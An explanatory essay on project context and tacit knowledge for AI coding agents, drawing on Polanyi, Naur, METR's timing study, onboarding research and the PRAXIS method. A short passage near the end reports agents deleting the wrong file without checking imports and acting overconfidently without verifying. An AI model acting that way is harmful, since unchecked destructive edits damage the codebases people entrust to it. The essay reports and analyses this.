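# Onboarding cost and tacit context for AI agents in a company's codebase

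## What context does work in a company's codebase need?

Large codebases grow over many years, and the people who wrote a given part have often moved on by the time somebody needs to change it. Whoever makes the change needs project context, which is the knowledge that the request leaves out: where the relevant code is, why earlier engineers built it that way, which other systems depend on it, and what the people who approve changes will accept. New employees acquire this context over weeks or months, partly by reading and partly by making mistakes that colleagues correct. AI systems that write code often start each task without it, so companies that use them have had to ask what it consists of and how much of it people can write down.

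### How a change gets into the code

Suppose a company sends its business customers a monthly file of their invoices, and one customer wants the file to show each invoice's currency. Someone in support writes an issue, a request for a fix or a feature: "Add currency to the monthly invoice export." The code that produces the file is in a repository, which stores a project's code and the history of changes to it. An engineer takes the issue, copies the repository to a laptop, finds the code that writes the file, adds a column and runs the tests, small programs that check whether the rest of the code still behaves as expected. The engineer then opens a pull request, a proposed change that shows line by line what was added and removed. A reviewer, usually a colleague who knows that part of the code, accepts it, rejects it or sends it back with comments. Once it is accepted, a maintainer, who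 looks after the repository and decides which changes go in, merges it into the shared code. In a small team, the reviewer and the maintainer are often the same person.

Suppose a reviewer sends the pull request back. The engineer put the new column next to the amount, where it is easy to read, but a large customer's accounting software identifies columns by position, so new ones have to go at the end. The reviewer also thinks the few lines that format the currency belong in a different part of the code. The engineer met the requirements in the issue, but the change was unacceptable because the issue mentioned neither point.

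An AI agent can follow the same path. An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools. The model requests an action, such as searching the files or running a test, receives the result as text, and continues until the task seems finished. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study of developers working with an agent, describes how one handled a real bug report. The agent searched the codebase, described the problem, attempted a fix and, when the developer asked, added a test. The developer then reviewed its edits and rejected one that wrongly altered a function call. The model behind that agent is now several generations old. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, February 2026) describes a product that a team at OpenAI built without writing any code by hand. Agents there could reproduce a bug, fix it, open a pull request, respond to comments and merge the result, though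 Lopopolo warns that this depended heavily on how the team had set up that repository.

Agents do not retain what they learn on the job the way engineers do. Burke (2026), in *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents*, explains that the model does not change during a working session, and that any continuity comes from text the surrounding software feeds back to it. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The largest windows now hold millions of tokens, or word fragments, but every token of company knowledge leaves less room for the code and the reasoning (Bakal 2026, *Knowledge Activation*). The engineer whose column came back will remember the accounting software next time, but an agent that begins its next task with a fresh window will know about it only if someone has written it down where the agent will find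 it.

### Four kinds of project context

Some project context is already in the repository. In the invoice case, this includes the location of the export code, the tests that cover it, and perhaps an old commit message explaining the column order. An agent has access to all of this but has to find it first. Context files, which are standing instructions for agents kept in the repository, are one attempt to shorten the search.

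Other context is written down outside the codebase, in chat, tickets (the entries of a work-tracking system) or design documents, and the difficulty is getting access to it and finding it. For example, the finance department may have decided in a ticket two years ago which currency codes the company uses. Lopopolo's example is a discussion on Slack, a workplace chat service, in which a team agreed on an architectural pattern. An agent that cannot find that discussion is in the same position as an employee who joined three months later. OpenAI's team moved more and more of this material into the repository. A company could also give its agents access to the chat archive.

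Unwritten knowledge is context that an insider could state in a sentence but nobody has recorded, such as the rule about the accounting software. Meta (2026) reports real cases from one of its data-processing pipelines, which has more than 4,100 files. Two configuration modes use different field names for the same operation, and anyone who swaps them gets wrong output with no error message. Dozens of values are labeled "deprecated", which normally means they are obsolete and can be removed, so even a competent human programmer new to the codebase might well delete them. They have to stay because the format in which programs save and exchange data depends on them. Agents without such facts guessed, and often wrote code that compiled but was subtly wrong.

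Meta's claim that nobody had written any of this down before seems slightly too strong. The company found its patterns by having agents read every file, and the most productive question it asked them was about knowledge buried in code comments. At least some of the facts had therefore left traces, but the pipeline lacked a clear statement of them where a newcomer would look. Mary Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, calls this kind of context implicit, meaning that a reader could in principle infer it from other information. Other unwritten facts leave no trace in the code at all. Shaw retells the experience of an engineer named Binns, whose software measured wafers in a semiconductor plant. When Binns changed some data that the software collected for internal use, other teams complained because they had come to rely on it. Binns learned of this dependency only from the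 complaints, although it could have been stated in one sentence.

Tacit knowledge, in the strict sense, is context that people use but find hard to put into words. The invoice reviewer can probably say why the formatting code belongs elsewhere, but could not write a rule that would settle the next hundred such questions, and may not be able to explain what makes one proposed change look sound and another look risky. Shaw gives an example from a chemical plant where managers had moved the instruments into a central control room. Experienced operators had been anticipating problems from small signs they noticed as they walked around, such as a change of sound or a whiff of oil, and they could not pick up those signs in the control room.

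People in the industry often use "tribal knowledge" or "tacit knowledge" for anything colleagues know but haven't written down. Shaw's "tacit context" includes the undocumented reasons for design decisions, many of which a designer could write down in an afternoon. This loose usage obscures the distinction that matters most here, between knowledge people can put into words and knowledge they can't, because only the first can be supplied in writing. One sentence in the right file is enough to protect Meta's deprecated values. A team can write down examples and rules of thumb for the reviewer's judgement, but the rest has to come from practice and correction, or from ability the worker already has. The sociologist Harry Collins makes a similar distinction in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. He separates "relational" tacit knowledge, which people could describe if someone made the effort, from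 bodily skills such as balancing on a bicycle and from what people absorb by living in a society.

Models learn largely from examples, so they may pick up tacit knowledge, including much general programming judgement. But the examples are mostly public. Bakal notes that training on open-source code teaches a model the conventions of open-source projects, and that more public text will not contain what is private to one company.

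### Polanyi on knowing and telling

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". He had made the argument earlier, in *Tacit Knowing* (1962). A cyclist can keep their balance without being able to say how, and may even be wrong about how they do it. Polanyi explains this by distinguishing our awareness of the whole we attend to from our awareness of the many particulars we rely on to do so. A batsman, for example, has to watch the ball and will miss the stroke if they look at the bat.

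He finds the same structure in recognition. A description of a face usually fits millions of other people, yet we recognise the person at a glance. The British police of the time had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, but used the picture only as one clue among others. Doctors learn to recognise a disease, and taxonomists an insect species, through long practice under a teacher, because the textbook description is not enough.

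Polanyi argues that we can teach a skill without being able to put all of it into words. He says instructions work only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to work out what the words refer to, and in doing so discovers something the teacher could not say. He accepts that the limit on what can be put into words can shift. Studies of movement can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, which helps in training, but a person who has learned these acts separately still has to find the knack of combining them.

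Polanyi was not writing about software, so the comparison needs some care. A reviewer who sees at once that a change does not fit is acting more like someone recognising a face than someone working through a checklist. But cycling and recognising faces involve the body and the senses, whereas code is already text. Patient analysis could therefore probably turn more of a reviewer's judgement into explicit rules than it could of a cyclist's balance, though Polanyi's examples don't show how much more.

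### Naur on programs as theories

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the computer scientist Peter Naur argues that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He uses "theory" in a special sense, drawing on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has a theory of a program can work on it competently and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

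Naur's main evidence is a story about a compiler written by group A. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, and had the annotated code, extensive written design discussion and the right to ask group A for advice. In several major cases, B's proposals ignored facilities that were built into the compiler's structure and documented at length, and instead added patches that would have ruined the design. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without A's guidance. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made that structure ineffective.

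A second case concerns a system of about 200,000 lines that monitors industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it since the design stage. They relied on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance from the producer, but they regularly got stuck on problems that the first group solved easily.

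Naur concludes from this experience that a programmer who has the theory can do three things that documents do not fully convey: relate each part of the program to the part of the world it deals with, explain why each part is as it is, and respond well to a demand for change. The third depends on noticing how a new demand resembles something the program already does. Naur holds that no list of criteria can capture such resemblances and, like Polanyi, uses faces as an example. He concludes that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program continues to run, and that re-establishing the theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". Newcomers therefore have to work closely with people who already have the theory. If no such people remain, Naur would rather discard the code and let a new team solve the problem afresh.

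The computer scientist Donald Knuth agreed that programming is theory building but thought it unproved that documents can't convey the theory. Miller quotes him in *Defending the Incommunicability of Programs* as believing that better methods of documentation can communicate everything that maintenance requires. Knuth had worked on one such method, literate programming, in which the programmer writes code and an explanatory essay together. Miller replies on Naur's behalf that no document can contain the theory because it is a form of knowing how to do something, and a person could know every true statement about juggling and still be unable to juggle.

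Miller's point about juggling is sound, but I doubt it answers the objection. Knuth's argument requires only that a document enable a capable reader to build the ability, not that the document contain it.

Students do master Newton's mechanics with the help of textbooks, though they also need exercises. The compiler story fits Knuth's view about as well as Naur's, since it shows only that one set of documents failed one group of readers, not that all documents must fail. Group A's help also seems to have consisted largely of things its members could put into words. They had not foreseen every question, but once group B made a concrete proposal, they could explain what was wrong with it. Much of what Naur calls theory therefore looks like unwritten knowledge that people can state when asked, and the tacit part is the ability to see resemblances that lets an insider produce the answer.

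Agents have made the dispute a practical one. Burke observes that, on Naur's view, the model cannot learn the theory, and the programmer still has to hold it. In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) treats code as a medium that holds knowledge. An agent that runs a short program to find out how an outside system behaves can write the answer into the project's code for later use. Code has an advantage over prose because a machine can run it to check whether what it records still holds. In the invoice case, a test that fails whenever someone moves the existing columns would protect the customer's accounting software even from a worker who has never heard of it. The same test would be little help to someone deciding whether to split the export into two files. Code can hold some of what programmers know, but this does not establish that it can hold all of Naur's theory.

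### Why a task can be short for one worker and long for another

The time a change takes has three parts: finding the necessary information, making the edit, and redoing it after review. The first and last take almost no time for a high-context worker, who already knows the project well. To make the invoice change, this worker opens a familiar file and adds a line at the end. To add the same line, a low-context worker, who is new to the project, has to search for the export code, perhaps work out which of two versions is in use, ask finance about currency codes, wait for a reply, and then revise the pull request when it is sent back over a customer nobody mentioned. In Meta's pipeline, adding a single data field affects six subsystems that have to stay consistent with each other, and an engineer who does not know there are six cannot tell when the job is finished.

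Onboarding cost is the time and effort a newcomer spends acquiring project context. Employees can spread it over many tasks. If learning a part of the codebase takes time *c* and each edit there takes time *w*, an employee spends roughly *c* + *nw* on *n* similar tasks, while an agent that starts from nothing each time spends *n*(*c* + *w*). This estimate is crude, since tasks overlap only partly and old knowledge goes stale. Agents also read far faster than people, which can make *c* small when the context is in the repository. Fast reading does not help when only a colleague knows the answer and that colleague is unavailable.

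Bakal describes new engineers and agents going through the same cycle, in which they guess at a convention, violate it, get corrected, and run into the next one. Engineers do this for weeks or months, while an agent does it within one context window, which fills up with failed attempts and corrections. In both cases, senior engineers spend time supplying what the newcomer could not infer, and no estimate of the task includes that time.

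## How much faster are people who already know the codebase?

Few researchers have timed insiders and newcomers on the same work. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, regularly pays outside professionals to attempt tasks so that it knows how long each one takes a person. In 2025, it compared their times with its own staff's on four small jobs, and the outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long.

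### METR's experiment on its own repository

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used five issues that METR staff had resolved in an internal repository as part of their ordinary work. The models METR tested had not seen the solutions in training. One issue had two parts, so there were six tasks.

Outside contractors then attempted the same work. Reviewers read each solution as they would a pull request and scored it 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1. This is closer to how companies review code than an automated test is, and such a test might well have passed the invoice engineer's misplaced currency column.

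| Task | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Contractor's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue 1 | 5 | 81 | 1 | 16 |
| Issue 8 | 20 | 113 | 0.25 | about 5.5 |
| Issue 9, first part | 235 | none reported | – | – |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 | 69 (on a slight variant) | 1 | 14 |
| Issue 10 | 20 | none reported | – | – |
| Issue 11 | 5 | 93 | 0.75 | 18.6 |

On the four tasks with times for both groups, the maintainers took 35 minutes in total and the contractors took 356. The lowest ratio of contractor to maintainer time, on Issue 8, is probably too low, because the contractor spent 113 minutes on a solution that scored only 0.25.

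Knowing the repository also helped with reviewing. In METR's records, maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to score a solution, while contractors took 8. Maintainers also agreed with each other far more, with correlations of 88% to 91% between their scores, compared with 50% to 60% for contractors. The maintainers seem to have shared a standard for acceptable work that the contractors could not fully work out from the code and the issue.

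### How the models did on the same issues

METR gave the issues to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, three models from 2024. They are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the pattern of their failures is still informative.

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's standard tasks, the horizons of these models were about 9 minutes for GPT-4o, 29 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 39 for o1, so each should have completed a typical five-minute task more often than not. Issue 11 asked for simple comments in ten Python files. A maintainer finished it in under five minutes, but the models failed in all 30 runs.

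The result is less surprising if Issue 11 counts as a 93-minute job, as it was for the contractor. Across the whole set of issues, Kwa and colleagues found that the contractors' times predicted the models' success reasonably well, while the maintainers' times made the issues look much easier than they were for the models. This is a weak test because there were so few issues. The models did manage some of the work, such as reliably adding a missing step that creates a folder in one stage of a data pipeline.

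The contractors and the models had trouble with different things. Contractors often did not know the tools and techniques used in the codebase. They asked questions such as "what is DVC?" (a tool for tracking versions of data) and "what is bootstrapping again?" (a statistical method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data). The models knew all this, but had difficulty with the wider context that work in a real codebase requires. The contractors' times may therefore have predicted the models' results partly by luck, since a job could slow a person down for reasons that would not affect a model.

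In another task in the same paper, the worker searches through folders of research papers for one fact. For a second version, METR replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names and removed the name of the report from the question. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1 succeeded more often, in 50% of runs instead of 34%. The original question mentioned "the AR report", and o1 often searched for exactly that phrase, found nothing because the phrase in the file was "ARA report", and guessed. Without the name, it searched more widely. This was a single task, but it suggests that human times are an uncertain guide to how much missing information affects a model's performance.

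### Does the ratio measure context?

*Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the whole gap reflects the value of project context, because the contractors were highly skilled and a lack of skill is therefore unlikely to explain their times. The people METR hires do have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most of them went to leading universities.

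However, the question about bootstrapping suggests a gap in general knowledge, because a statistician on their first day at METR would not have needed to ask it. Part of the ratio probably reflects how well each person's background suited the work, and the experiment has no group to separate this from knowledge of the project. A fairer test would include engineers who already use the same tools and methods elsewhere.

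The maintainers were also unusually well placed to work quickly. In a small team, the person who resolves an issue is often the one who knows that part of the code best. That person may have worked out the fix while writing the issue, in which case some of the diagnosis happened before timing began. A METR engineer from another project might have needed much longer than five minutes. The ratio compares someone close to the best available insider with a complete outsider, and most pairs of workers in a company differ less in how well they know the code.

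METR also reports only four pairs of times, all from one repository, with a single contractor time for each task. One contractor worked on a slightly different version of the task. Two tasks, including the only long one, have no contractor time. If contractors tried those tasks and gave up, the true gap is wider than the table suggests. The maintainers' times are all multiples of five, so they appear to be rounded. On Issue 1, a true time of three minutes would raise the ratio from 16 to 27, and a true time of seven would lower it to less than 12.

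These problems make the size of the gap uncertain, but they are unlikely to account for all of it. Three jobs that took insiders about five minutes took skilled outsiders more than an hour each, and neither rounding nor a moderate difference in background would produce a gap that large.

### A multiple or a fixed cost?

The differences in minutes between contractors and maintainers are more regular than the ratios, which range from 5 to 18. The contractors took 76, 93, 64 and 88 minutes longer, even though one of the jobs was four times as long as the others. One would expect this if newcomers spend a roughly fixed time finding their way around, about 80 minutes here, and then work at something like an insider's speed. A five-minute job would then take a newcomer 85 minutes, or 17 times as long, and a 20-minute job would take 100 minutes, or 5 times as long. Both figures are close to what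 METR observed.

Four data points are too few to tell whether contractors need a fixed amount of extra time or a constant multiple of the maintainer's time, and the two give very different estimates for longer tasks. The first part of Issue 9 took a maintainer 235 minutes. With a fixed cost of 80 minutes, a contractor would have finished it in a little over five hours. At ten times the maintainer's time, which is the ratio of the totals, it would have taken 39 hours, or about a full working week. A measured contractor time would have been most useful for this task.

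For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from large open-source projects such as Django, people estimated how long each fix would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the codebase. Kwa and colleagues had contractors without that preparation try six of the tasks. Four tasks estimated at under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while two estimated at 1 to 4 hours took between two and three hours. Missing context therefore seems to have affected the short tasks much more than the long ones, relative to the estimates, which fits a fixed delay better than a constant multiple. The comparison is loose, though, because it sets measured times against guesses, and the 1-to-4-hour category is wide enough that even a rough guess would probably be right.

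A reply to the LessWrong essay takes the same view of longer jobs. The commenter argues that ratios of 5 to 18 arise when someone applies months of accumulated context to a job that takes minutes. For a month-long task that needs a lot of context, such as adding an optimisation step to a compiler, the commenter estimates, without measuring it, that already having the context might make someone only two to four times as fast, and that on some tasks it would make almost no difference. The essay's author agreed that the gap should shrink as tasks get longer, but was less sure how to adjust for it.

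Longer jobs usually touch more of the codebase, so there is more to learn. A newcomer who adds a field to Meta's pipeline has to understand six subsystems, while one who writes comments in ten files may need to understand only what the comments are for. The time needed to learn the context probably grows with the length of the task, but more slowly. METR still lists the gap between low-context and high-context work among the ways its benchmarks differ from real jobs (METR 2026), which affects how its forecasts should be read.

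### How long new developers take to catch up

Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, compares the contractors whose work METR timed to skilled engineers in their first day or week at a job. Research on new employees gives some idea of how long they take to work as fast as their colleagues, although the studies use different end points and few publish actual times.

One participant in *Charting a Path to Efficient Onboarding* (2024), a study of software professionals' experience of joining projects, said newcomers take about two sprints, or a month, on average to make a first contribution. They go on needing help for longer. *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development* (2019) concludes from interviews that an organisation can expect to support a new team member for around three months. *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams* (2021) cites earlier research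 that the process can take more than six months, even for developers who come from elsewhere in the same company. These developers already know many of the company's tools and habits, so more of what they lack is specific to the new team.

The most detailed measurements come from Microsoft. In *Ramp-up Journey of New Hires*, Rastogi, Thummalapenta and colleagues used the records of eight product groups with several thousand developers. They measured how long new hires took to make their first check-in, meaning the first change to reach the main version of the code, and how long they took to match the median output of existing employees. New hires caught up first in the number of changes they made, later in lines changed, and last in files changed. This order makes sense if they were acquiring context, since a change that spans many files requires understanding how those files fit together.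 The company kept the absolute times confidential, so the paper reports only relative ones.

Mid-level and senior hires took about 20% longer than people fresh from university to make their first check-in, by median time, and about 22% longer to catch up on the number of files changed. If new hires were held back mainly by a lack of general programming skill, the experienced ones should have been faster. This is better evidence than METR's that what they lack is local knowledge, but it isn't conclusive, because senior hires may be given harder work. New hires who answered a survey also said that already knowing the right languages and tools had helped them.

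The same survey went to 1,189 recent hires, of whom 411 replied. Two thirds of those who answered the question said poor documentation delayed their first check-in. They found having a mentor and asking questions early helpful, and some said the most useful colleagues were those who had only recently got up to speed. Such colleagues may still remember what they had to be told, which veterans may no longer notice.

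He, Shen and Zhang (2023), in *Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 5*, describe some of Google's research on how new engineers get up to speed. DX's summary of the paper, *Developer Onboarding and Ramp-Up Time*, reports that the researchers compared records of coding activity with survey answers from more than 3,000 new engineers. Coding time per line and the number of lines submitted tracked how well engineers felt they had settled in. Both measures were too erratic to judge individuals but usable for groups. When the pandemic forced new engineers to start remotely, they took three to six weeks longer to get up to speed. They could presumably still read the code and the documents, so the delay suggests that people in the office had been giving each other a good deal of context, though other disruptions from the pandemic could account for some of the delay.

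Companies that sell tools for measuring developers publish more precise numbers, but these deserve less weight. Reock (2026), in *Developer ramp-up time continues to accelerate with AI*, reports that new developers at DX's client companies now take an average of 33 days to merge their tenth pull request, down from 39 in late 2025. An earlier comparison found 91 days for developers who did not use AI and 49 for those who used it daily. Daily users may differ from non-users in many ways, and AI makes it easier to produce ten pull requests whether or not the developer understands the system. Reock acknowledges that the measure does not capture quality, rework or depth of understanding. The Microsoft data also give reason for caution, because developers who made their first check-in early did not reach full output noticeably sooner afterwards. Pluralsight's *How to decrease your software engineers'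 ramp times using Flow* gives an average of six months, from data on 2,642 engineers, but this is the time until new engineers match their longer-serving colleagues, so it does not contradict the 33 days.

None of these studies isolates the effect of project context. New hires also wait for permissions, set up their machines, attend training and sometimes move to another country, and an agent skips most of that. The months in these studies are therefore an upper limit on the time a person spends learning a codebase, and they include useful work newcomers do along the way.

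### When onboarding pays for itself

Whether it is worth learning a codebase depends on how often the knowledge will be used. Suppose that onboarding takes 40 hours, an assumed figure, and that each small task then takes 5 minutes instead of 81, as on METR's first issue. Each task saves 76 minutes, so the total time saved exceeds the 40 hours (2,400 minutes) of onboarding on the 32nd task. After 100 tasks, a worker who went through onboarding has spent about 48 hours in total, and one who started from nothing each time has spent 135.

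The break-even point depends heavily on the assumption that onboarding takes 40 hours. If colleagues spend another 20 hours answering questions, it moves to the 48th task. If onboarding meant three months without any useful output, roughly 500 hours, breaking even would take 395 tasks. If missing context adds roughly the same amount of time to every task, the number of tasks matters rather than their length. A team with a steady stream of small fixes would then gain the most from people who know the code, while someone who comes in for one large project may never need full onboarding.

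The calculation overstates the benefit of formal onboarding for people, because it assumes that an untrained worker takes 81 minutes on every issue. A real contractor would remember something from the first issue and do the second one faster. Doing the work is a form of onboarding, and according to DX, experienced developers at Google preferred to learn from real tasks on their main project rather than from tutorials.

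The assumption does fit a worker who forgets everything between tasks. Such a worker never recovers the 40 hours, so the best it can do is learn just enough for each task, which took METR's contractor about 76 minutes, and start over on the next one. An agent reads quickly, so this learning may take it little time. But although the models in METR's experiment took less than an hour and a half to write the comments for Issue 11, they got them wrong, and somebody who knew the repository had to catch the mistakes.

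## Why can an agent not get the missing knowledge by reading the repository?

The models that failed on METR's Issue 11 had access to the repository, as agents in companies usually do. *BeyondSWE* (2026) observes that most coding benchmarks assume the repository contains the main information needed to solve the problem. This assumption often fails inside a company, because some of the necessary facts were never in the repository. Others are there, but an agent may have to combine several files to see them, may not know to look, or may read the right lines and not use them.

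### Facts that nobody recorded

Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people who build software agents at 12 organisations, then surveyed 80 other practitioners about the findings. They report that agents retrieved only what people had written down. Design reasons, old constraints and project conventions were often only in developers' heads. A better search tool does not help with this knowledge, because it is not in the repository. One interviewee asks the developer why the code is the way it is, but "the model has no way to ask".

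Whether an agent can ask depends partly on how a team sets it up. Some teams in the study had their agents pause and refer such gaps to a person, and about 84% of survey respondents rated this effective. A similar share favoured turning recurring knowledge into reusable written instructions. These are opinions rather than measured effects, and 15 of the 20 interviewees worked at large technology companies. Lyu and colleagues warn that people who build agents may describe them too favourably. That bias would make any weakness these people volunteer more believable.

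Kumar and colleagues studied developers who gave an agent some of this knowledge. In early 2025, 19 Microsoft developers used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 33 open issues in open-source repositories they had worked on before. They dropped four issues for outside reasons and resolved 16 of the other 29. The researchers noted which prompts contained expert knowledge, meaning things the agent could not observe directly in the issue or its surroundings. In one such prompt, a developer told the agent that the project does not usually set an upper bound, apparently on a version number.

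The developers succeeded on 14 of the 22 issues where they gave the agent expert knowledge, and on 2 of the 7 where they gave none. Two more successes in the smaller group would have closed most of that gap, and nobody assigned the developers to share or withhold what they knew. The timing of the help is more informative. Expert knowledge appeared in 49% of the prompts that asked for a new change and in 65% of those that asked the agent to revise one. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the way good managers leave the details to the engineer and then give feedback. It also fits Naur's compiler example, in which group A could say what was wrong once it saw a concrete proposal.

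### Code shows what was done, but seldom why

A codebase records the decisions that engineers carried out. The alternatives they rejected may survive in a closed pull request, but people often rule out an idea in conversation, before anyone writes code for it. Suppose a program waits up to 30 seconds for a reply from a bank. That limit could come from a contract with the bank, a measurement, or a guess. The line of code is the same in all three cases, but an engineer can safely change it only if the limit was a guess or the measurement is out of date.

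Shaw describes several attempts, reported in papers at a 2026 software architecture conference, to work out a system's design from its code using AI. They largely succeeded in recovering the modules, their interactions and their dependencies, but largely failed to recover the abstractions that had led to that structure. Shaw gives no figures, so the size of the gap is unclear. Not every task requires knowing the reasons behind a design. An agent can add a column at the end of the invoice file without knowing why columns go there, but it would need to know why before redesigning the export.

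### A rule spread across components

*PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a failure in which the agent had all the code it needed to call. The project's software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a user's question, then passes them to a language model along with the question. It finds these passages by converting the question and the documents' passages into lists of numbers and comparing them. The agent had to write a function that sets up and returns the search engine. Its function ran without errors but passed none of the tests, because it broke two rules that were not written down anywhere in the project.

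One rule was that passages must go through the same template as users' questions. Code elsewhere in the project wraps each question in this fixed piece of text before converting it to numbers, and the numbers for questions and passages do not match up properly unless both use it. The agent converted the passages without the template. The conversion function accepted them, so the only symptom was worse search results.

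The other rule concerned the code that calls the language model. The agent passed this code to the search engine, as the task required, but did not add it to a shared register. Two other parts of the system, which break questions down and compose the answers, look it up there. Without it, they would silently use a default model and give wrong results.

Both rules are agreements between components, so a reader has to look at both sides to notice them. An agent that starts from the function it is writing tends to read the code that function calls. It has less reason to open code that will later depend on what the function leaves behind. Meta's pipeline has the same problem on a larger scale, across six subsystems.

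### No sign that anything is missing

When a program refers to a function that does not exist, the resulting error shows the agent what to search for, but breaking a convention often produces no error. In the case above, the agent never looked for information about either rule, and Jiang and colleagues found nothing in its written reasoning to suggest that it had noticed it was missing information.

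They ran preliminary experiments to try to separate this problem from that of finding code. They tested the open-source agent OpenHands, running the model DeepSeek-V3.2, on KoCo-Bench, a set of programming tasks from 25 specialised projects. The agent's code passed all the tests on 19.1% of tasks. When the researchers gave it the source code of everything the correct solution depends on, the success rate rose by about a fifth, to roughly 23%. They then had the agent explore the repository and summarise what it had learned about that code, but adding the summaries brought a relative gain of only 4.8%. Even with the dependencies found for it, the agent failed on more than three quarters of the tasks, though some of those failures may have been ordinary programming mistakes.

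Agents also skip checks they could have made. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that agents completed functions without inspecting the other files involved. When asked to delete an irrelevant file, they removed the wrong one without checking which files the rest of the code imports. One developer in Kumar and colleagues' study complained that the agent "never stopped thinking it knew how to solve the problem".

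People also overlook gaps in their knowledge, but unfamiliar tools remind newcomers that the gaps exist. METR's contractors asked about tools they had never heard of. A model that already knows the tools may get fewer hints that the project itself is unfamiliar.

A search tool's confidence scores are a poor guide to whether the repository contains the answer. For *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026), Qin and Xie collected 50 issues whose solution lay outside the repository, for example because a library was faulty or the user had made a mistake. On these realistic cases, setting a minimum score did not help detect that there was nothing relevant to find.

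### How PRAXIS draws out the rules

Jiang and colleagues conclude that what they call tacit knowledge stays hidden until someone does development work and is spread over components that depend on each other. They also conclude that an agent without this knowledge does not realise it is missing. Their method, PRAXIS, therefore makes an agent practise on a codebase before it receives real tasks.

PRAXIS first builds a graph of the repository that links two functions if one calls the other or uses data the other produces. It picks functions that contain business rules, that many others call, or that call many others. It removes the body of each one and asks the agent to write it again from a description. PRAXIS then runs the agent's version and the original on the same inputs and shows the agent every case where the outputs differ. The agent has up to three rounds to correct its version. If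 it still fails, PRAXIS shows it the original code.

The agent then writes short notes on what it got wrong. Each note contains a rule, the situation where it applies, the evidence for it and a confidence score between 0 and 1. PRAXIS attaches the note to the function it concerns and copies it, where relevant, to connected functions up to four steps away. If two notes with confidence *c*₁ and *c*₂ express the same rule, the merged note gets 1 − (1 − *c*₁)(1 − *c*₂). Two notes at 0.6 are each below the method's threshold of 0.7, but the merged note reaches 0.84. This formula treats the notes as independent evidence, which probably overstates the confidence when the same model wrote both.

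During a real task, the agent does not have to search for the notes. Those attached to functions that call its target appear at the start, and others appear whenever it searches, reads or edits the code they concern. The practice functions did not overlap with the test tasks. The share of KoCo-Bench tasks solved rose in every combination of agent and model that the researchers tried:

| Agent | Model | Without PRAXIS | With PRAXIS |
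|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| SWE-Agent | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.0% | 35.1% |
| OpenHands | GPT-5.5 | 16.0% | 42.8% |
| OpenHands | Qwen3.6-Plus | 26.0% | 27.5% |

The percentages are consistent with a set of 131 tasks, so the gain is 17 tasks in the first row and only two for Qwen3.6-Plus. The best competing method with DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 27.5%, six tasks fewer than PRAXIS. On a second benchmark, of bugs in scientific software, the success rate rose from 27.2% to 31.2%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 gained most because it combines strong general ability with less exposure to these domains in training, but they did not measure that exposure. Oddly, GPT-5.5 on its own did worse than the older DeepSeek model, so something in the set-up may have held it back.

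### Tacit, or only unwritten?

Most of what PRAXIS extracts is not tacit by the strict definition, since the agent writes it down in plain sentences. Two engineers sorted a sample of 75 notes and found that about 35% were business rules, 24% concerned ways of using interfaces, 23% were agreements between components and 15% covered error handling. A developer on the project could probably have stated most of these if asked. Shaw would call the template rule implicit, because someone who reads the code for both questions and passages can infer it.

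Jiang and colleagues say that tacit knowledge exists only in developers' minds and rarely in the source code. Their own method casts doubt on this, since it obtains the knowledge from the source code. The agent solved 32.1% of tasks with the full method and 27.5% with a version without practice, in which it extracted the notes directly from the code. They take this drop as proof that direct analysis cannot recover tacit knowledge. But OpenHands alone solved 25 tasks, the version without practice 36 and the full method 42, so 11 of the 17 extra successes did not depend on practice. Practice seems to help, but much of the benefit came from reading the code beforehand, organising the results and showing them to the agent at the right moment.

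PRAXIS still resembles how people acquire tacit knowledge, because the agent tries, fails and compares its attempt with a better one. But comparing outputs can reveal only rules that affect the code's behaviour. The agent would learn that the invoice export puts new columns last, but would learn nothing about the customer's accounting software.

Kumar and colleagues describe something closer to tacit knowledge in the strict sense. A developer watching the agent run tests felt that they were taking too long and concluded, from experience with the repository, that they were failing. The developer did not tell the agent, which took longer to work this out. Even this knowledge could become a written rule once someone noticed it, though few people would think to write it down in advance.

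### Code that agents do not find or do not use

Sometimes the repository does contain what the agent needs, in a form that requires no inference. Qin and Xie measured how often agents reach it in 287 cases from 25 public repositories. In some cases, the agent received a reviewer's comment and had to find the other files needed to act on it. In others, it received the output of a failing test and had to find the source of the fault. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, never reached any of the needed files in 27% to 29% of cases. An agent using the smaller GPT-5.4-mini missed them all in 35%. These figures may somewhat overstate the problem, because the list of needed files comes from what developers changed, and other files might also have been useful.

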